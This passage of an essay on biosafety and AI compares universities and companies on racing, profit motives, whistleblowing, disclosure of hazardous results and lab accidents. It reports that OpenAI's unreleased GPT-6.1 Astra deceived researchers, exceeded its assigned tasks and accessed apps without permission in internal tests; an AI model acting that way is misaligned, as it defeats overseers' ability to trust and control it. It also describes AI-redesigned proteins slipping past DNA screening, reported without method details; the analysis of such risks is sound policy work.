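Multiplying the first row by the last gives a rough estimate of the citations scientists can expect to lose from the risk of being beaten at this stage. Scientists act as if the expected loss is about 16%, when it is really about 0.6%. Some of the pressure to hurry therefore comes from overestimating the risk, and better information might reduce it. The fear is more reasonable for novices, whose later work received 34% fewer citations after they lost a race, compared with 16% fewer for veterans.

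### From poor work to dangerous work

Hill and Stein's study is not direct evidence about safety, because it measured errors in protein models rather than spills or infections. The checks in their survey included repeating key experiments and proofreading the manuscript, but no safety procedures. A virologist in a hurry might skip a repeat experiment, which nobody enforces, and still wear the full protective suit, which inspectors do enforce. Still, the study makes it plausible that racing also reduces safety, particularly in the many small decisions that no inspector sees.

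Hill and Stein's study also can't show that universities are worse than companies, because it groups university and industry scientists together, as both have reasons to publish first. One of their examples of haste is AstraZeneca accidentally giving half doses to some volunteers in its COVID-19 vaccine trial, an error they think probably resulted from extreme time pressure. The scientists who hurried least had public money and a mission other than publishing, which makes them more like the non-profit AI laboratories that Bengio proposes than like an ordinary professor's group or a company.

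Later teams of structural biologists solved many of the poor structures again and recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost that Hill and Stein estimate at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. But repeating the work more carefully would not undo the harm after a pandemic virus escapes or a thief copies an AI model.

The H5N1 experiments looked like a race to be first, because two groups succeeded at about the same time, but there is no evidence that either cut corners on safety. The flu researchers' voluntary pause may have held for a year partly because the leading groups stopped together, so none gave the others a head start. A laboratory that stopped alone would have risked losing the credit without preventing the experiment.

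Structural biologists once had an informal rule of this kind. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, often the hardest step, others usually left it to finish the job. The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret. Some journals have instead promised to treat a paper that narrowly lost a race like any other new paper. Researchers then lose less by being careful, and the policy does not depend on rivals trusting each other.

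### A deadlier virus has few buyers

Drug companies make money by preventing or treating disease. A company that makes a live vaccine wants a weakened virus, and one that makes an antiviral drug can usually test it on viruses that already exist. Making a flu virus spread more easily would produce nothing to sell, while an escape could bankrupt the company. These incentives support Gerald Epstein's doubt that any private firm does such work.

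The commercial motive is stronger for some other risky experiments. A company with a new antiviral has good reason to find out whether a virus could become resistant to it, and a vaccine maker may want to know whether a virus could evade its vaccine. The US government's 2026 funding ban includes weakening vaccine protection among its seven outcomes. Companies can also do risky work under contract. The NIH commissioned the H5N1 experiments from universities, but a biotechnology firm would have had a commercial reason to do them if the NIH had offered it the money.

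In biology, academic career rewards are probably more dangerous than the profit motive, at least for experiments on transmissibility. A surprising result about a feared virus can make a scientist famous even if the virus has no commercial value.

### Capability is what AI companies sell

In AI, by contrast, the profit motive pushes companies towards greater risk. Customers pay for more capable models, and the abilities they want are often the ones that could cause harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company fix its systems or help a criminal break into them. A model that works for hours without supervision saves its users time, but it also has more opportunity to do something they did not want.

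OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and two more models a few weeks later, and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The researchers raised concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by CNA (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

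This is good evidence that a company can stop a project despite commercial pressure. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a fast-moving market, and no law or funder is known to have forced it to. The decision also fits the argument that company managers can halt a project more easily than a university can.

But GPT-6.1 Astra was a fairly easy case, because its faults also made it a worse product. Few businesses want an assistant that lies to them and uses their systems without permission, so caution was also profitable. A harder test would be a model that does whatever its user asks, including serious crimes. Such a model might please nearly every paying customer, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

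OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision about a model's safeguards to people with a commercial interest in the outcome. An internal group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This conflict of interest resembles that of the NSABB, whose members advised on research funded by the agency that managed them, except that a company's managers may also own shares in it.

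OpenAI's safety rules also allow for competition, reflecting the same fear of losing a race that scientists have. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI has a reasonable argument, since holding back alone may achieve little once a rival has released something just as dangerous. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

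Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Like the flu researchers' pause, an agreed slowdown would help because nobody would fall behind by waiting. But OpenAI released three models that month.

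Some employees doubt that their companies will hold back unsafe models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people for the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood what a release could mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought the executives were out of touch with the risks.

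The companies gave Axios a different account. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. These specific measures count for more than a general promise. But Anthropic has sold shares on the stock market this year, so its managers now have public investors to satisfy.

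Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But they described a real disagreement inside both companies, and the models had not been released when they spoke. The evidence shows pressure in both directions, but not which is stronger.

One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies that make them. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would not prevent accidents. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The profit motive would also remain, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research or build other products.

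### Professors have shares too

Universities have commercial motives too. Since 1980, American universities have been able to own patents on inventions they made with federal money. They license these patents to companies, and professors start companies or consult for them. Fouchier had patents and ties to industry, and the pharmaceutical industry paid for the Canadian horsepox work. A scientist in this position may want to be first for both reputation and money.

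The NIH requires the researchers it funds to disclose significant financial interests to their university. This helps if a professor owns shares in a company that would benefit from an experiment. It works less well if the university owns a relevant patent, because the university then has a conflict of interest of its own while managing the researcher's.

Defenders of universities can reply that professors have tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Tenure and academic freedom, the principle that scholars may pursue and publish unpopular ideas, let professors criticise their funders, colleagues and employers without losing their jobs, and few company employees have comparable protection.

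The argument from tenure is strong on dissent but weaker on risk, because tenure protects professors who want to do a dangerous experiment as well as those who object to it. In 1987, a Montana State University professor released altered bacteria without approval and received only a reprimand. Tenure also doesn't guarantee grants, so a scientist who offends the field's main funder may keep the post but lose the laboratory. Michael Imperiale thought of this possibility when he voted on the H5N1 papers.

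### What happens to people who object

Several senior professors publicly criticise risky virology. Richard Ebright and Marc Lipsitch have done so for years and kept their posts at Rutgers and Harvard, whereas the AI employees who spoke to Axios had to hide their identities. But this comparison makes universities look better than it should, because Ebright and Lipsitch mostly criticise work in other people's laboratories, while the AI employees were talking about their own employers' unreleased products.

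A fairer comparison is with the students, technicians and junior researchers who do much of the work in a university laboratory. They do not have tenure, and they depend on one professor for their references, their place on papers and sometimes their visas. A student who leaves after a dispute may lose years of work. Hill and Stein found that losing a race hurts novices most, which gives junior researchers another reason not to slow a project down.

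An unhappy AI researcher can often find another well-paid job. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, saying publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. Leaving is still costly for employees whose wealth is in company shares, and it removes critics from the place where they could do the most good.

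Companies can also use financial pressure to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. After the terms became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI also released former employees from the promise. A university would find it hard to impose such a condition on a professor, whose job includes public criticism.

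Some legal protections for whistleblowers apply equally in academia and industry. Organisations with federal contracts or grants may not punish employees for reporting a substantial danger to public health or safety to managers, Congress or certain officials. This protection does not cover telling a journalist.

Protecting researchers from punishment is of limited use if nobody has to act on their warnings. OpenAI's researchers only had to persuade their own managers, who then cancelled a release within the company. Ebright could speak freely about the H5N1 work, but he had no authority over the laboratories in Wisconsin and Rotterdam, and both published their results.

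## Who publishes dangerous results, and who withholds them?

University scientists normally publish what they find. A paper should explain the work well enough for others to check and repeat it, so a scientist who wants to leave out the method has to justify the omission to editors and reviewers. In a company, by contrast, an employee usually needs permission to publish. The company can reveal what helps it win patents, customers or investors and keep the rest secret.

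AI companies' safety reports are an example of selective disclosure. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that the company assesses its models' biological capabilities and describes the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Outsiders therefore read about tests that the company chose and ran. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI finds no strong evidence in such tests that AI can help amateurs develop biological weapons, largely because the tests reveal so little. The group still thought that Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its precautions, since the danger was plausible.

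Academic openness has limits too. *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a policy of the publisher Springer Nature, allows editors to seek expert advice on a paper that someone could misuse. Editors decline the paper if the risk outweighs the benefit. They may also remove a published paper, though this does little once people have downloaded it.

### Secret methods and secret risks

Secrecy slows the spread of hazardous knowledge, because anyone who wants to repeat the work must first rediscover the method. It also hides from outsiders the work's risks and mistakes, including a weak reason for doing the experiment.

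These effects come mostly from different pieces of information. Someone who wants to do harm needs the method. A regulator or a worried neighbour needs to know what a laboratory plans to do, who approved it and what has gone wrong. The laboratory can often tell them this without publishing the method.

The separation between plans and methods is imperfect. Knowing that something is possible already helps an imitator, and the conclusion of the H5N1 papers alone revealed that the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Outside experts may also need the method to judge whether a danger is real. Still, it matters a great deal whether a laboratory discloses its plans or its methods.

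### Horsepox

In 2016 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleague Ryan Noyce made a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company that hoped to sell it as a smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Horsepox does not infect people, but the smallpox virus is a close relative. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus today. Critics feared that the horsepox work would help someone make smallpox without a sample from either laboratory.

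The university's biosafety officers approved the horsepox experiment. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected that the main danger had little to do with biosafety, because it came from the information in the paper and extended far beyond the laboratory. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that American dual-use rules did not apply to privately funded work in Canada. It adds that they would probably not have applied to federally funded work in the United States either, because horsepox was not on their list of agents.

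Few outsiders knew about the experiment until it was over. Evans belonged to the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research. In 2015 he told a different WHO group that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a pox virus. But the smallpox committee did not hear about the horsepox work until November 2016, when Evans gave an unscheduled talk about the finished virus, according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist at his first meeting of the committee, called it "a unilateral act".

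More openness at the start might have made the experiment unnecessary. In 2014 Evans tracked down a natural horsepox sample from 1976 at the CDC, but he did not pursue it because he worried that a forgotten restriction on it could stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, who ran Tonix, told NPR that he had not known the sample was available and would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had. Evans thought the two had discussed it. The paper explained how the team had made the virus, but it described the only known specimen as "unavailable for investigation" and did not give the commercial reason for making the virus.

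Evans, the professor, and Tonix, the company, both wanted to publish. Evans was following normal academic practice. Lederman said Tonix could not communicate with investors and partners without publishing, and that a patent application would make everything public anyway. A licensed vaccine could also have earned Tonix a resellable government voucher, potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) found the business case for the vaccine even weaker than the scientific one. But a young company can benefit from a published result long before it has a product. Companies are therefore not always more secretive than universities, since one that needs to impress investors may be as keen to publish as a professor who needs a grant.

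Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) reported that two leading journals had rejected the paper by August 2017 and that at least one journal had raised biosecurity concerns. PLOS ONE then sent it to a special committee of about half a dozen members, who discussed it by email for a couple of weeks and did not consult outside security experts. The chair, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well and sat on the same WHO committee. As at the Geneva meeting on H5N1, the reviewers understood the science but had much less expertise in judging misuse.

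McFadden thought the paper added little to published methods. Volker Thiel, who edited it for PLOS ONE, took a similar view. In *Synthetic viruses* (2018), he called the fears valid but saw no major change in the likelihood that someone would bring back smallpox. Endy disagreed, saying the PLOS ONE paper contained things he would not have known how to do. David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's H5N1 paper, thought it reasonable to ask the journal to hold back some details while people discussed the risks. PLOS ONE published the paper in January 2018.

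Evans and Noyce took more care over publication than this account may suggest. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) wrote that they had obtained a legal review and that four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request. They argued that repeating the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and scarce facilities, and that governments should control dangerous viruses instead of the technology for making them. Possessing smallpox virus is already a crime in Canada. Their argument is good when applied to amateurs but less reassuring about a government weapons programme, which would have trained scientists and would not fear Canadian law.

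Inglesby objects to relying on journals because a paper that many of them refuse needs only one to accept it, and this objection is hard to answer. To use invented numbers, if each of ten journals independently had a 20% chance of accepting a hazardous paper, the chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. He wanted special review before hazardous experiments start, with much more openness about the proposals, and non-publication as a last resort when that review has missed something.

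The publication did have one benefit for defenders. Companies that make DNA to order often check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a 2026 history of those checks, describes how the federal government and the DNA industry began to consider stronger screening after the horsepox work. They may not have needed the full method to see the problem, however, since the news alone had alarmed security experts in 2017.

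Publicity also does not guarantee attention. In *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, Koblentz writes that when Tonix later announced it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, hardly anyone seemed to notice.

### A drug company's warning

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, published a warning about the misuse of drug-discovery AI but left out the instructions. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked it to talk about such misuse. "The thought had never previously struck us," the company's researchers wrote later, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). When they tried it with their own software, within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons.

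Nobody made any of the molecules. The researchers wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow the list or test any of the molecules on it, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They briefed the White House science office. No outside committee is known to have told them to stop.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) then described the exercise in Nature Machine Intelligence but left out many details. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, recalled that the journal and its reviewers had asked for much of the redaction, although the data and software were widely available (Ekins, in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*). In this case, an academic journal wanted more secrecy than the company that proposed to publish,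 though the paper also had academic and government co-authors and the NIH had helped pay for the research.

Readers lost little from the redaction, because the authors mainly wanted to warn other companies that ordinary drug-discovery tools could be misused. But it left a disagreement that is hard to settle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has often failed in practice, and that new controls could be premature. The obvious way to answer her would be to make and test some of the molecules, which would be far more dangerous than the original exercise. The authors were right to leave that question open, but policymakers have to act on the warning without knowing how large the risk is.

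Urbina and colleagues recommended controlled access, which limits who can use a hazardous tool or dataset, or what they can do with it. For instance, a developer might keep its model on its own computers and answer users' queries, and share the code and data only on request. They also wanted universities to teach computing students about misuse, and proposed a hotline for reporting people who try to develop toxic molecules for anything but medicine.

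### Microsoft's two years of silence

Microsoft used controlled access in a project on DNA screening. In late 2023 its researchers began testing whether AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software would not recognise them. Thousands of the redesigned proteins got past the software. Microsoft kept the project confidential for two years.

The researchers handled the gap much as software companies handle a security flaw, first telling the people who could fix it and telling the public only after the fix. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and from Aclid, which makes screening software. The group had improved and deployed the screening by the time *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in Science in October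 2025.

The published paper left out the most sensitive data and code. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds them and checks who is asking and why before it shares anything. In 2011 the NSABB wanted something similar for the H5N1 papers, but the NIH concluded that nobody could set it up quickly.

Microsoft's researchers had several advantages over the NIH. They planned the arrangement during a long project, whereas the flu papers were already with journals. A private non-profit is also less exposed to the freedom-of-information laws that worried Francis Collins. Finally, delaying publication gave suppliers time to fix the screening gap by updating their software, but a few months' delay would not have produced a vaccine against an airborne H5N1.

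For up to two years, the silence kept all but a few of the governments and laboratories that relied on DNA screening from knowing how easily someone could get around it. The researchers had told only those few. The delay was probably worthwhile, because announcing the gap earlier would have alerted attackers before anyone had closed it. Microsoft was in an easy position, since the flaw was in other companies' software. A company that finds a similar gap in its own product has more reason to prolong the silence, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing so to protect the public or its sales.

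Controlled access also depends on choosing the right people. Under NTI's framework, developers would match access to the risk and verify that users are legitimate (NTI). An August 2026 report by the research organisation RAND recommends protecting hazardous biological tools and data, including some that contribute to important medical advances, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). But an insider with good credentials could misuse what they receive, and an honest researcher at a little-known university may struggle to qualify.

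The horsepox, drug-discovery and DNA-screening cases make companies look fairly open about danger, but only because somebody published each of them. Companies and professors who keep quiet about a hazard leave no case to study, although most professors have less to gain from silence than companies do.

### Biological AI models

Biological AI models learn patterns in DNA, proteins or other biological data, much as a chatbot learns from text. They can predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein, which is useful in medicine. Some could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

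In 2025 RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 "red", meaning high concern, and 15 "amber", meaning they needed closer case-by-case review. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open, so anyone could download and change them. Epoch AI's broader count, also from 2025, found that only 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. Many of those models are harmless and need none, so the red tools are a better measure of the danger.

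These headline figures do not separate universities from companies, so they can't show which is more careful. Academic habits probably explain part of the openness, because many biological models come from research groups that routinely release code and weights with a paper. Some safeguards are missing because they are technically difficult to build. Developers often train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, says this approach is still only theoretical for biological models. Leaving hazardous data out of training is becoming more common.

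The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California that works with nearby universities, openly released its model Evo 2 in 2025, along with the code and data. Evo 2 was trained on DNA from all kinds of living things, but Arc excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. This makes the model less useful for research on those viruses, including some work that could help against outbreaks. A company selling such a model might have kept the viruses in the data and charged approved customers for access. Arc wanted everyone to be able to use and study the model, so it had to decide on its precautions before the release.

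RAND is building an observatory that will keep its index up to date, partly with automated searches for new tools. RAND plans to publish summaries and share the detailed assessments only with trusted government audiences. A list of the most dangerous tools helps regulators, but it could also help someone looking for one. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to assess their own models and find voluntary safeguards. This may help small university groups that have no safety staff, if they use it.

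### Companies that give their models away

Some companies publish more than a cautious academic might. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, promised in October 2026 to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model, by 4 November (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The model was on the public model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Releasing weights can help a company compete with larger rivals, because other developers adopt the model and build products on it.

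Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It also trained a version with that material left in and tested both on exploiting real software flaws. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports the scores alongside those of two other open models.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
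| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal worked only modestly. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. One likely reason is that Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which also help in finding software flaws.

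Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That standard depends on how capable other developers' models are. DeepSeek's open model scored higher and the best closed models were stronger still, so Moonshot could meet the standard with a model that was very good at hacking. As those models improve, the standard will allow Moonshot to release more dangerous ones. OpenAI's promise to consider relaxing its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system has a similar weakness.

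Still, Moonshot did more than many academic developers of biological models. It looked for a particular danger, accepted a product that was weaker in that area, and published the comparison that shows how little the precaution achieved. Outsiders could not have judged the precaution without the 90.5% figure.

A government may eventually take some of these decisions away from developers. In October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and to restrict AI tools that find software flaws. If the final rules cover published weights, Chinese AI companies could be in much the same position as Fouchier, who needed an export licence for a scientific paper.

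### Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending private code to an AI company. Academics can also study an open model in ways that a company might not allow, and may find a fault that its developer missed or did not disclose.

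Critics reply that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A company that keeps its weights private and secure can block a criminal's account, watch for misuse and add new safeguards. Moonshot has given up most of that control over the copies it released. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the strongest biological guardrails are in a handful of closed models, but they offer little practical security if people can get the same answers from a capable open model.

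Because a developer can release a model later but can't undo a release, it can make sense to wait even if a release will probably do more good than harm. Suppose a developer could spend another year studying a model before releasing it. The public would lose a year of benefits, B. Waiting would avoid an expected harm of p × c × H, where p is the probability that the release would be disastrous, c is the chance that a year's study would reveal this in time, and H is the size of the disaster. If p is 1%, c is 50% and H is 1,000 times B, the expected harm avoided is five times B, so waiting is well worthwhile. If H is only 100 times B, the expected harm avoided is half of B, so waiting is not worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and in practice people disagree most about p and H.

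H should include only the harm that the release adds. If attackers can already download a similar model, or read a similar method in older papers, one more release adds little. McFadden used this argument for the horsepox paper, and Moonshot's standard relies on it too. It is sound when the older material is equivalent, but experts can disagree about that, as Endy and McFadden did over whether the horsepox paper was new. The argument also encourages a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, that together add a lot of danger.

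Openness helps defenders most when they can act on what they learn before attackers do. Software companies can sometimes repair a flaw within days, although many customers are slow to install the repair. Defences against a new virus take much longer, because somebody has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. DNA screening should be easier to improve, since suppliers can update their software and the horsepox paper gave a public warning in 2018. Yet in June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* still described most screening as voluntary and uneven, with no universal requirement for suppliers to check every order to the same standard.

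## Do universities or companies have more laboratory accidents?

Universities in Canada report about nine times as many accidents per laboratory licence as companies do. Canada is one of the few countries where this comparison is possible, because its law requires laboratories to report accidents with all but the mildest pathogens, whoever funds the work. American records either leave out most companies or do not identify the sector where an accident happened. But the laboratory escape known to have infected the most people this century came from a vaccine plant.

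The available records variously count exposures, laboratory-acquired infections and escapes. An exposure is contact that might infect someone with a pathogen, such as a prick from a contaminated needle. A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a worker catches through an exposure. In an escape, the pathogen gets out of the laboratory. Most exposures infect nobody, so a sector can have many exposures and few escapes.

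### What American laboratories report

The Intercept and its collaborators obtained reports from the NIH describing hundreds of laboratory accidents between 2004 and 2021. Many involved less dangerous pathogens, and most did not lead to an infection. The Intercept's *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident* (2022) describes one that did, at Washington University in St. Louis in 2016. A graduate student working alone on a Saturday pricked her finger while handling a mouse infected with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause lasting joint pain. She saw no blood and told nobody. Four days later she had a fever, and only then did she tell her supervisor. Mosquitoes that can carry the virus were abundant in southern Missouri, so she could have started a local outbreak, although a chikungunya specialist said that Americans' indoor habits made this much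 less likely.

The NIH heard about this accident only because the student became ill. The arms-control researcher Lynn Klotz found seven more infections from between 2004 and 2017 that laboratories had at first missed or failed to report. In 2015 the University of Minnesota told the NIH about four accidents that an employee had not passed on, one of them from 2013. The university learned of them only after a journalist asked its biosafety committee for information. The true number of accidents is therefore higher than the number reported, but nobody knows by how much.

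These reports can't show whether companies have a lower accident rate than universities. They cover accidents with recombinant DNA at institutions that follow the NIH's rules, so a company that takes no NIH money could have many accidents that never appear in them. They also don't include the number of people doing such work, which is needed to calculate a rate.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the law on the most dangerous pathogens, covers companies too. Laboratories reported 233 potential releases to it in 2015, according to Metro US's *First ever biosafety report details 199 mishaps with toxic agents*. They reported 193 releases in 2018, according to an official report quoted by the campaign group Judicial Watch. In 2024 there were 273. The program counts any exposure at work as a release, and none of the 2024 releases made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory.

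Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases in 2024. These are places such as hospital laboratories, which may discover a select agent in a patient's sample after staff have already handled it. Registered institutions reported the other 83, but the program does not divide those by sector. It does show which kinds of institution work with select agents:

| Type of institution | Share of the 230 registered | Access approvals for individuals | Approved for level 3 | Approved for level 4 |
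|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 36% | 3,517 | 69 | 2 |
| State or local government | 29% | 972 | 65 | 0 |
| Company | 17% | 1,221 | 16 | 0 |
| Federal government | 13% | 2,763 | 20 | 5 |
| Private non-profit | 5% | 752 | 11 | 1 |

Academic institutions have nearly three times as many access approvals as companies. If people in both sectors did similar work equally carefully, academic laboratories would probably have nearly three times as many releases. The sectors cannot be compared at level 4, because no company has approval for select-agent work there.

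The same accident can also count in one record and not in another. If a well-protected worker spills a pathogen in a level 3 laboratory, the NIH expects a report. The select-agent rules don't require one, on the assumption that the worker's protective equipment prevented an exposure, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019).

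Some universities publish even small incidents, which makes their laboratories look more dangerous than laboratories that publish nothing. Boston University's *NEIDL Agent Incident Reporting Summary July 2021* (2021), for example, includes torn gloves and a mouse bite at its high-containment laboratories, along with the university's response to each.

### Lists of known accidents

Other researchers have searched journals, news stories and official documents for accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that someone could use as a weapon or that need similar safeguards. The events include research accidents, accidents in weapons programmes and deliberate attacks. The list does not separate universities from companies, and it classifies work as academic research by default when details of who was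 doing it are missing.

About twenty of the entries name a civilian university, and hardly any name a company. That difference may partly reflect how the accidents came to light. Fourteen of the university entries date from 2003 to 2006, years for which Edward Hammond's Sunshine Project had asked many universities for their accident records. Manheim and Lewis think that many of the events would otherwise have stayed unknown. Companies do not have to answer public-records requests, so Hammond could not have obtained their records in the same way.

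Searching the scientific literature alone finds few accidents. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 events. Manheim and Lewis suggest that accidents go unreported partly because workers expect to be blamed and laboratories may lose funding. Companies have similar reasons to keep quiet and may also fear losing customers.

Official counts of laboratory accidents can leave out deaths. Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago researcher, died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain of the bacterium that causes it. The select-agent rules excluded that strain, so the Federal Select Agent Program can still report that no laboratory worker has died from select-agent work at a regulated laboratory since the program began in 2003.

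*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found published reports of 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Academic laboratories had 118 of the infections and vaccine laboratories had 22. The type of laboratory was unclear in 77 cases, and the review has no separate category for companies.

A single outbreak probably accounts for much of the academic total. It infected 109 people with Salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, mainly students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. Students' failure to wash their hands after a microbiology class is a real safety problem, but it is weak evidence about how safely professional virologists work.

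Blacksell and colleagues attribute 11 of the 16 escapes to "research or university laboratories", but most of the 11 were at government sites, including the CDC, the NIH and a US Army proving ground in Utah. Tulane University's primate centre is the only site that clearly belonged to a civilian university alone. An escape in Singapore involved a university and a government institute, and one in Taiwan was at a military university's laboratory. They warn that their figures depend on voluntary reporting and may be "the tip of the iceberg".

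### How unequal reporting can reverse a ranking

Suppose sector A is more open about its accidents than sector B. A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year.

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-years | 1,000 | 250 |
| Accidents | 200 | 100 |
| True rate per laboratory-year | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Share of accidents reported | 80% | 25% |
| Reports | 160 | 25 |
| Reported rate per laboratory-year | 0.16 | 0.10 |

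A is half as dangerous as B, but its reported accident rate is 1.6 times as high because A reports 80% of its accidents and B reports only 25%. Each sector's reported rate is its true rate multiplied by the share of accidents it reports. Dividing the ratio of the reported rates (1.6) by the ratio of the reporting shares (80% ÷ 25% = 3.2) therefore gives the true ratio, 0.5.

Nobody knows what share of its accidents each sector reports, and it isn't obvious which sector's share is higher. Many universities must report to the NIH, and public ones must also answer records requests. But their students may hide an accident from a supervisor, as the student in St. Louis might have done if she had not fallen ill. A company can order its staff to report every accident to a manager and still tell nobody outside the company.

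### Are academic laboratories many times more dangerous?

Writers on laboratory safety often repeat that academic laboratories are many times more dangerous than industrial ones, frequently without citing a source. The Canadian data allow a partial test of this claim. Canada sorts pathogens into four risk groups, and any facility that works with group 2 or above needs a federal licence and must report exposures without delay.

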